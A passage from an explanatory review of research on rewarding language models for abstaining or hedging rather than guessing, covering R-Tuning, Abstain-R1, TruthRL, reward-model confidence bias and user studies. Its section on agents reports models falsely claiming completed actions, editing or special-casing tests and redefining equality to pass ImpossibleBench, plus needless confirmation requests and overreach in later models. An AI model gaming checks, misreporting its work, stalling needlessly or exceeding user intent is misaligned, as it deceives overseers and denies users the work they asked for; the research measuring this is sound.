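Later work, such as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), usually describes the target for the second set as "I don't know". The main version of R-Tuning kept the correct answer for every question and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Only a variant replaced each answer in the second set with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known". Zhang and colleagues preferred the main version because the variant discards correct answers that the model could have learned from.

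The variant's results on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, show how this can go wrong. Trained this way, LLaMA-13B answered 44.0% of the questions from familiar subject areas and got 87.1% of those right, or 38.3% of the whole test. An ordinary fine-tuned copy of the same model, which answered everything, got 66.5% right. Even if that copy was right on every question the variant answered, it was also right on questions the variant declined, and these made up at least 22.5% of the test.

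The labels seem to be the cause, because they were out of date by the end of training. They recorded what the model could do before fine-tuning, when it answered 41.5% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning made the ordinary copy much better at these questions, while the variant learned to answer about as many as the pretrained model had answered correctly.

A single attempt is also a noisy test of knowledge. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that knows nothing will guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, and those questions will go into the "certain" set. OpenLLaMA-3B's accuracy on MMLU before training was 21%, about the level of guessing. After training with the variant, it answered only 5.8% of the questions and got 22% of those right, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions by having the model answer each one ten times and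 counting those with the most varied answers as uncertain. Wei and colleagues later used R-Tuning as a baseline for the rewards in *TruthRL*.

### Abstain-R1: rewarding the model for saying what is missing

Telling the dog's owner "I don't know" is of limited use, because the owner needs to hear that the dose depends on the dog's weight. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, added a reward for identifying the missing information. One of their examples asks for the value of x² + y, where x is a positive number satisfying cos(arctan(x)) = x. The equation fixes x² at about 0.618, but a good response points out that the question doesn't define y.

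They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 4,600 examples taken mostly from the datasets in AbstentionBench, with reasoning and responses written by DeepSeek-V3. The second used GRPO on the problems that Shi and colleagues had constructed, about 30% of them unanswerable. Each unanswerable problem came with a reference statement of what was missing, and a small verifier model judged whether the response's explanation matched it. The rewards were:

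| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with no correct explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

(Every response in the required format also earned 1 point, which cancels out when the whole group earns it.)

Suppose that out of eight responses to the x² + y question, five invent a value for y, two decline vaguely and one declines and names y. The mean reward is (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/8 = 0.2, so the advantages are −0.2 for inventing a value, +0.1 for declining vaguely and +0.8 for declining and naming y. If six of the eight responses name y later in training and the other two decline vaguely, the mean is 0.825 and a vague abstention has an advantage of −0.525. Training therefore encourages vague abstentions at first and discourages them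 once the model usually names y.

The −1 penalty for declining answerable questions is meant to keep the model from abstaining too often. Without it, the trained model declined 36.2% of answerable questions and answered 46.1% correctly. With the full penalty, it declined 20.4% and answered 57.2% correctly, but it also declined fewer unanswerable questions (68.1%, down from 82.4%).

This penalty makes abstaining score lower than a wrong answer whenever the question has an answer, so a model that doesn't know the answer but can tell that one exists does best to guess. Asked for a stranger's recorded birthday, for example, it does better to guess a date than to abstain. Abstain-R1 is a method for detecting incomplete questions, and when the model itself lacks the knowledge to answer, the method's incentives are worse than those of the ordinary binary reward.

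The main results are on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions that Liang and colleagues built by the same process as their fine-tuning data, together with test problems from Shi and colleagues:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains and explains correctly | Abstains on answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
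| Same model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% | 10.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, did better on unanswerable questions than two far larger models. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it also preserved performance on those. But the fairer comparison is with the version trained without unanswerable questions, which reached 67.5%. By that comparison, including unanswerable questions lowered accuracy by about ten points, considerably more than in Shi and colleagues' experiment. If the two versions did equally well on the questions that Abstain-R1 answered, then the other version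 correctly answered about half of the answerable questions that Abstain-R1 declined.

The version trained only on answerable questions is also the clearest demonstration of the original problem. Before this training, the model declined 9.4% of unanswerable questions. Afterward, it declined 4.4% and almost never abstained elsewhere.

The model learned to explain what is missing mostly in the supervised stage. With reinforcement learning but no supervised stage, it declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5%. Removing only the reward for explanations lowered the share correctly explained from 55.1% to 50.2%. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, had a large effect without any training.

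### Agents and impossible tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It can also be given tasks that nobody could complete in the circumstances, and here the incentives can be worse than for a question. An agent that reports it couldn't finish scores zero, while one that falsely claims to have finished scores whenever the checker wrongly accepts the claim. If a pass scores 1 and the checker accepts one false claim in fifty, a false claim scores 0.02 on average, so training slightly favours it over an honest report.

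OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, says that the company's earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions that it hadn't. It notes that models can learn to trick fallible graders because success earns a high reward. To try to correct this in gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the model didn't have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, the browsing tool was switched off or returned errors, or the user asked about a missing image.

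OpenAI then measured how often responses misrepresented what the model had done or knew:

| Evaluation | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |

In coding, the rate fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The improvements are large, but some of the improvement may have come from other differences between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and the card doesn't include a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without the infeasible tasks. The evaluations also closely resemble the training tasks, so they are a favourable test.

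*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks impossible by changing the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, a function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Another version of the benchmark keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The instructions are to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so a model that behaves honestly will fail. Any pass means that the model found a way around the specification, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

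For the larger, multi-file tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if both the original correct solution and the unchanged program failed it. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when one test was altered and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On the short single-file problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Models also counted how many times the test had called the function and returned a different answer each time.

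The prompt strongly affected how often GPT-5 cheated on short problems with contradictory tests. Its cheating rate was 92% when it was told to implement the specification and pass all the tests, but 1% when it was told to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification. The prompt mattered less on the larger tasks, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

Those larger tasks gave the agent up to ten submissions, with no option to stop after a failure. The researchers tried letting the agent end the run by submitting a short message that flagged the task for human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Given an acceptable way to report a problem, GPT-5 could apparently recognize one in most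 of the runs where it would otherwise have cheated. This fits the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning text. Adding the option is also much cheaper for a developer than retraining, although someone must be available to read the flags.

OpenAI has continued to measure this behaviour. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reports testing for the deceptive behaviours first discussed in the GPT-5 card, using prompts representative of actual use. It added two behaviours that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmation. This looks like an agent's form of over-abstention, since the model puts off work it could have done. Rates measured on ordinary prompts also measure something different from ImpossibleBench, because they depend on how often users ask for something impossible. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports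 a related tendency of the model to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding, which it did more often than GPT-5.5.

### Recognising missing information, or recognising the examples

A model could earn all of these rewards without learning anything general. Problems rewritten by o3-mini may be recognisably awkward, and a model could learn to decline awkward problems rather than unanswerable ones. Tests check for this with questions from other sources, but many of them contain only unanswerable questions, so a model can pass by declining everything unfamiliar.

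Within mathematics, there is good evidence that models learn to recognize unanswerable questions. After training on o3-mini's rewrites, Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP, a set labelled by people, up from 1%. The same training lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of ordinary school word problems, only from 90% to 88%. The two sets are similar in style and difficulty, so a model that was merely reacting to o3-mini's phrasing, or was reluctant to answer word problems in general, would not produce both results.

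Shi and colleagues' most striking transfer result doesn't show whether the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones. The same model went from 1% to 94% on the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a set of factual questions that includes, for example, where all aliens are located. They take this as a sign that training on mathematics taught the model to reason about the limits of its own knowledge. But they left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions and tested accuracy only in mathematics, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%. Similarly, the R-Tuning variant that replaces answers declined at least 97% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, including one about the lifespan of an invented animal, but it also declined more than half of the answerable questions in ParaRel.

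Liang and colleagues report both kinds of question on a benchmark that their model never saw in training, Abstain-QA:

| Test | Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test (same sources as the training data) | Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 |
| Abstain-Test | Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | +47.7 |
| Abstain-QA (new) | Before training | 30.0% | 15.3% | +14.7 |
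| Abstain-QA | Abstain-R1 | 40.1% | 16.8% | +23.3 |

On Abstain-Test, the original model was twice as likely to decline an answerable question as an unanswerable one, so its abstentions there had little to do with missing information. Training corrected this, raising the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 57 percentage points relative to the rate on answerable ones. On the unfamiliar questions, the relative increase was only 9 points. General caution would not explain that increase, but Abstain-R1 still answered 60% of the unfamiliar questions that had no answer. On SelfAware, training raised the abstention rate from 82% to 91%, again with no answerable questions for comparison.

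OpenAI's models also improved less on evaluations that differed more from the training tasks. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, misleading answers about missing images fell by 78 points on an evaluation that reproduced one of the training scenarios almost exactly. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of questions, recall rose from 44% to 53%. ImpossibleBench differs even more from the training tasks because the obstacle is a faulty test that the agent can get around. GPT-5 passed slightly more of its contradictory tasks than o3 did.

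Training that rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting when a task was impossible showed little sign of teaching it to decline factual questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA without web access, o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and 46% wrongly, so it abstained on almost none. On the same test, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, so it abstained on about 5%.

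## What human raters prefer and what users need

A checker gives every abstention the same score, but a human rater who knows that no record of a birthday exists can choose "I don't know" over an invented date. Often, though, a rater comparing two replies has no quick way to find out which is true. Tone and completeness are much easier to judge, and a confident answer usually does well on both. Raters are also less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text, according to a finding by Hosking and colleagues (2024) cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

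The reward model then learns whatever the raters' choices had in common. For each pair of responses to a prompt x, the usual training loss is

−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

where y_c is the response the rater chose, y_r is the one the rater rejected, R is the reward model's score, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Nothing in it depends on which response was true. If raters tend to choose the firmer of two answers they can't check, a firm tone will raise the score, including on questions that no rater ever saw.

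### What researchers found in 2024

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this preference in an open reward model from OpenAssistant and in the comparisons used to train it. They had the reward model score differently phrased replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86.

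The bias in the comparisons themselves was much smaller. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Raters disliked doubt but did not favor displays of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. These datasets don't hold the content fixed, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers.

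Raters who only slightly prefer unhedged answers can produce a model that seldom hedges. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer 55% of the time and the hedged version 45%. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the plain version higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If training includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the plain version by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting in direct preference optimization, this factor is about 7.4. A model that used to hedge half the time would then hedge about 12% of the time, though real training rarely reaches this optimum.

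Zhou and colleagues found that the base models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two copies of each response that differed only in an added confidence score, a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the original response. They also asked language models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

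To correct this, they trained the reward model further on the same kind of pairs, teaching it to prefer the high number on responses that raters had chosen and the low number on responses that raters had rejected. On school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with this corrected reward had a calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained in the ordinary way. However, the correction uses the raters' choice as a stand-in for truth, so where raters chose a fluent falsehood, it teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence in that falsehood.

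### Newer reward models

The bias persists. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard. They worded the same answer both as "The answer is..." and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A reward model that can do the task has good reason to score a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one. It should also score a hedged correct answer above any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one.

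The table shows how much each model's accuracy at picking the correct answer fell when that answer was hedged, averaged over four sets of questions. For MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it also shows how often a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer stated plainly. The figure after each arrow is the result after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer outscores plain wrong answer |
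|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.6% → 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 2.9% → 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28.3% → 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2.4% → 47.1% |

The first model, which Zhou and colleagues had examined, lost the least accuracy, partly because its accuracy was low to begin with. But it also penalised hedged wrong answers less than the newer models did. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time on MMLU.

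Fein and colleagues' correction doesn't require retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a direction that represents hedging, and subtracted each response's component along that direction before computing the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still usually scored plain wording higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and usually scored hedged wording higher when they had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models had some information about when hedging was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had been masking it. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so the correction's effect on what users see is untested.

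### How people rate an abstention

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people rate replies that contain no answer, not even a hedged one. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prewritten replies. Some replies were correct, some were hallucinations and some were abstentions, which read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly so. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two abstentions each, and two groups saw four each. In one group of each pair, the abstentions included a brief reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

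Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged about 3.8 and hallucinations about 3.0 (both calculated from the published averages and differences). Abstentions without a reason averaged about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 when abstentions were rare, but only to 1.41 when there were four abstentions, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers, so they had some doubts about them, but they were still more satisfied with them than with no answer.

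If a developer used these ratings as rewards, the incentive to guess would be stronger than under a binary reward, where the confidence threshold is zero. These ratings place the abstention well below the wrong answer, so the threshold is negative and a model would do best to answer even with no chance of being right. (Raters have sometimes rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, but there they had a reason to want no answer.)

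Ratings of single replies don't determine how people feel about the whole system, though. At the end of the session, participants rated it on 13 items, including trustworthiness, usefulness and intention to use it again. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly, except among people who scored high on a questionnaire about disliking uncertainty. They rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher on the five-point scale than the others, and they were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations.

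Abstentions did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgment. Users who did so in this experiment would have been wrong, because half the answers each system gave were hallucinations, whether or not it ever abstained. A model that abstains for good reason should be right more often when it answers, but the study didn't test whether people notice that over time.

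### What people do with a hedge

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a reply helped. Zhou and colleagues measured reliance directly with a trivia game in which an AI agent answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent about 90% of the time when the opening expressed confidence and about as often when it didn't mention confidence, but they looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it hedged.

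Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback after each. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so relying on all of them would have earned nothing overall. The groups differed in how well Marvin's wording matched its accuracy:

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the early rounds | Good decisions in the later rounds |
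|---|---|---|
| Confident when right, hedged when wrong | 97% over all rounds | 97% over all rounds |
| Five confident wrong answers among the first 20 | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged correct answers among the first 20 | 66% | 98% |

Unnecessary hedging did more damage at first than false confidence, but people recovered fully once Marvin's wording became reliable. People who had seen false confidence did not recover fully, and they also began to rely on hedged answers more often (9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first version), although every hedged answer in their game was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

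The 97% result also depends on hedges marking errors perfectly, and real models' hedges did not. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If a user had trusted only the confident answers, nearly half of those would have been wrong, and about a third of the rejected answers would have been correct.

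Other studies support the general effect. Nahar and colleagues cite work showing that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce people's reliance on a model. They also cite an experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and people accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users outside the laboratory rarely verify a model's output systematically. The wording of a reply therefore matters more, because it is the only warning many users will get.

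### What a wrong answer and a non-answer cost the user

The earlier threshold formula gave an abstention a score of zero. For a user, an abstention usually has a cost of its own, because the question is still open and has to be taken somewhere else. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user, a non-answer cost c and a wrong answer cost λ. With probability p of being right, an answer is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, and a non-answer is worth −c. Answering is better when

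p − λ(1 − p) > −c

p(1 + λ) > λ − c

p > (λ − c)/(1 + λ)

When c is zero, this equals the earlier threshold. Raising c lowers the threshold, and once a non-answer is penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

When someone asks for plot ideas for a detective story, a "correct" answer is an idea worth keeping. A bad idea takes a few seconds to discard, so λ might be 0.1. Getting nothing is more annoying than getting a bad idea, so c might be 0.3. The threshold is then (0.1 − 0.3)/1.1, or about −0.18, so the model should answer however unlikely the idea is to be good. The president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools, even called hallucinations an added bonus for generating ideas (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*).

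A parent might ask how much of a medicine to give a small child. If the model abstains, the parent has to call a pharmacist, which might be about as bad as a correct answer is good, so c = 1. A wrong dose could do serious harm, so we set λ = 99. The threshold is then 98/100, or 98%. At p = 0.9, which would be impressive on many tests, answering is worth 0.9 − 9.9 = −9 on average, compared with −1 for abstaining.

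| Request | λ | c | Threshold | Share of questions to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot ideas | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0% |
| A date, asked out of curiosity | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 40% |
| A child's dose | 99 | 1 | 0.98 | 98% |

The last column assumes that, for each kind of request, the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The penalties are invented, but any plausible ones will differ greatly between the first row and the last, so no single abstention rate can suit all three users. If a developer set the threshold at 40% for everyone, the writer would get no answer to two-fifths of requests, and 30% of the doses the parent received would be wrong.

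The harm a wrong answer would do also can't always be judged from the question. A pharmacist checking her memory might type the same words as the parent, but a wrong answer would do much less harm because she would probably notice the error. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how people in a particular setting rely on a model's wording, then adjusting the model to suit that setting.

### Would users leave?

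Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects to abstention on commercial grounds in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), a response to the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Most people don't ask a general chatbot about matters as serious as drug doses, and he argues that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon it. He compares this to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with confident ones, even when the confident ones turned out to be inaccurate. He adds that estimating uncertainty well takes more computation, which is hard to justify for a cheap consumer service.

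The 30% figure is weaker than the rest of the argument. Xing bases it on the paper's analysis of uncertain facts, which covers facts that appear only once in the training data, but people don't ask about facts in proportion to how often they appear there. Many requests, such as rewriting an email, don't depend on obscure facts.

Nahar and colleagues' satisfaction ratings support Xing's view of how users react to a single abstention. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was also slightly lower in the group that saw two explained abstentions than in the group that saw none (3.21 compared with 3.38). However, overall ratings of the system held up even when it abstained on 22% of questions, not far below Xing's 30%. But the participants were paid, the session lasted only about 17 minutes, and they had no rival chatbot to switch to. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give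 similar users models with different abstention rates and count how many came back.

Field evidence on uncertainty displays is also mixed. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers using a tool that estimated figures for their work and showed some of them a range instead of a single number. The researchers expected ranges to reduce trust and reliance, but found no uniform effect. Drivers' continued reliance on the tool depended partly on how accurate they thought its estimates were. People may therefore tolerate uncertainty better in a tool they use every day and can check against results, whereas most chatbot answers are harder to check.

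One reply to Xing is that a model can hedge instead of abstaining, which still gives the user something to work with. The cost model shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the parent always checks a hedged dose against the leaflet, which subtracts 0.5, and is as badly off as after an abstention if the dose is wrong. At p = 0.5, the hedged answer is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is better than the −1 for abstaining. But if one parent in ten gives the dose without checking, the average falls to about −5.4. People also relied on Marvin's hedged openings about one time in ten, though they had much less at stake. Hedging is therefore a good substitute for abstention when errors do little harm or users reliably check, but a poor one for doses.

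Search avoids part of the trade-off, because a model that looks up the answer is more likely to be right and needs to abstain less often. It doesn't help with an unlisted birthday, and it can create false confidence. According to experiments cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they provide only weak support. In comments published by IBM, Kate Soule, a product director for the company's Granite models, agrees that a model which always says "I don't know" is not very useful. She favours adding tools and verification layers that detect when a statement lacks supporting evidence.

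Companies can also sell more cautious products for high-stakes work, where customers have reason to pay for abstention. Xing accepts this for fields such as medical diagnosis, where an error can cost far more than the extra computation. Nahar and colleagues likewise argue that clinical and legal systems should keep strict standards for answering even if users find them less satisfying. A hospital's system can apply the 98% threshold to every question about a dose because its designers know what it will be used for. But the parent is more likely to ask the general chatbot, which has to infer from the question how much harm an error could do.

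## Three-valued rewards: paying more for "I don't know" than for an error

A binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, and people's satisfaction ratings are even lower for abstentions than for wrong answers. But people who plan to act on an answer usually prefer an abstention to an error. A three-valued reward builds this preference into training by scoring a correct answer highest, an abstention next and a wrong answer lowest.

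Wei and colleagues use a group of two responses to one question to show how a binary reward of +1 and −1 differs from a three-valued reward of +1, 0 and −1 in GRPO. One response is "I don't know" and the other is a wrong answer.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

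The binary reward gives the abstention and the wrong answer the same score, so the group produces no update. Under the three-valued reward, the mean score is −0.5, and the update makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

The earlier group of eight responses about a treaty had two right years, five wrong ones and one abstention. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, its mean is −3/8, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.375. If five years had been right and two wrong, the abstention would have got −0.375 instead. More generally, in a group of G responses with c correct and w wrong, the abstention's advantage (before any division by the standard deviation) is

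(λw − c)/G

This is positive when c/(c + w), the share of attempts that were correct, is below λ/(1 + λ), the confidence threshold. GRPO therefore estimates the model's success rate from the group itself and rewards abstaining when the estimate is below the threshold. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer, and unlike R-Tuning's labels, the estimate changes as the model learns.

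The estimate is rough, though. If the model is right 60% of the time and makes seven attempts, wrong answers will outnumber correct ones in about 29% of groups, and training on those groups will encourage the model to abstain when it should answer. The threshold is also the same for every question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstention's advantage to the question's difficulty, and *KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed three-valued reward can make a model abstain far too much.

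### TruthRL: the same model under two rewards

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on three sets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, where most answers need one fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where answers combine several. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The baselines included plain prompting, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, R-Tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the same GRPO training with a binary reward.

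These are the results for the Llama model on CRAG without documents (the abstentions are the remainder):

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

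The binary row supports the claim that training rewards can teach a model to guess. Before training, the model abstained on 15.4% of the questions. Binary training eliminated abstentions, raising correct answers by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7. Three-valued training produced 4.1 points fewer correct answers than binary training and 40.9 points fewer wrong ones, or about ten fewer errors for each correct answer lost.

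The drawback was clearer on MuSiQue, the hardest set. Without documents, the three-valued reward cut the Llama model's wrong answers from 83.6% to 16.0%, but it also halved the correct ones, from 16.4% to 8.2%.

A test on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, suggests that the model did not achieve these results by becoming cautious about everything. After training on CRAG, it declined only 2.7% of the problems and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training. The R-Tuning version declined 91.3%.

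### Richer rewards did not help

Wei and colleagues also tried adding information to the reward. In one variant, they sampled 256 responses to each question before training and labeled the question as unknown if none was correct. For those questions, the reward was +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. With documents in the prompt, this reduced the binary version's wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% on average over the four sets. Adding it to the three-valued reward left wrong answers at about 19% and slightly lowered the net score (correct answers minus wrong ones). They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. Three ways of adding a score for the quality of the model's reasoning also gave slightly lower net scores on CRAG than the plain reward.

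They then varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for CRAG with documents, and the correct answers are calculated from the other figures:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero is best because it gives the highest net score. But the net score uses λ = 1, which weighs an error and a correct answer equally, and a reward of zero trains the model for that same rule. For a user who considers an error three times as bad as a correct answer is good, the +0.5 version scores 3.1 and the zero version −1.6. The first step up in the table loses about one correct answer for every seven errors avoided, while the second loses 1.7 for every error avoided.

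### Reinforced Hesitation: setting λ for the domain

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose choosing the error penalty λ for each domain. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, builds λ into the training reward. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis.

They first tested whether a warning could get models to abstain without training. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, an "I don't know" option and told them that an error would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained, even at 100 points, where the confidence threshold for answering is 99%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they never abstained in about 70,000 answers, although the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. The warning made some models abstain more only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,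 where GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% without a warning to 21% at the highest penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that abstention has to come from training. But they tested models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5-mini's abstention rate changed greatly with the prompt in the comparison by Kalai and colleagues.

The first training experiments used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B with a different value of λ: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. With no penalty (λ = 0), the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got 3% wrong, and most of the abstentions were on the harder puzzles. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

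They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Most of the benefit came from raising λ from 0 to 1, which nearly halved the errors and lost less than one correct answer per hundred problems. Raising λ from 5 to 10 avoided only 2.5 errors per hundred problems and lost 19 correct answers.

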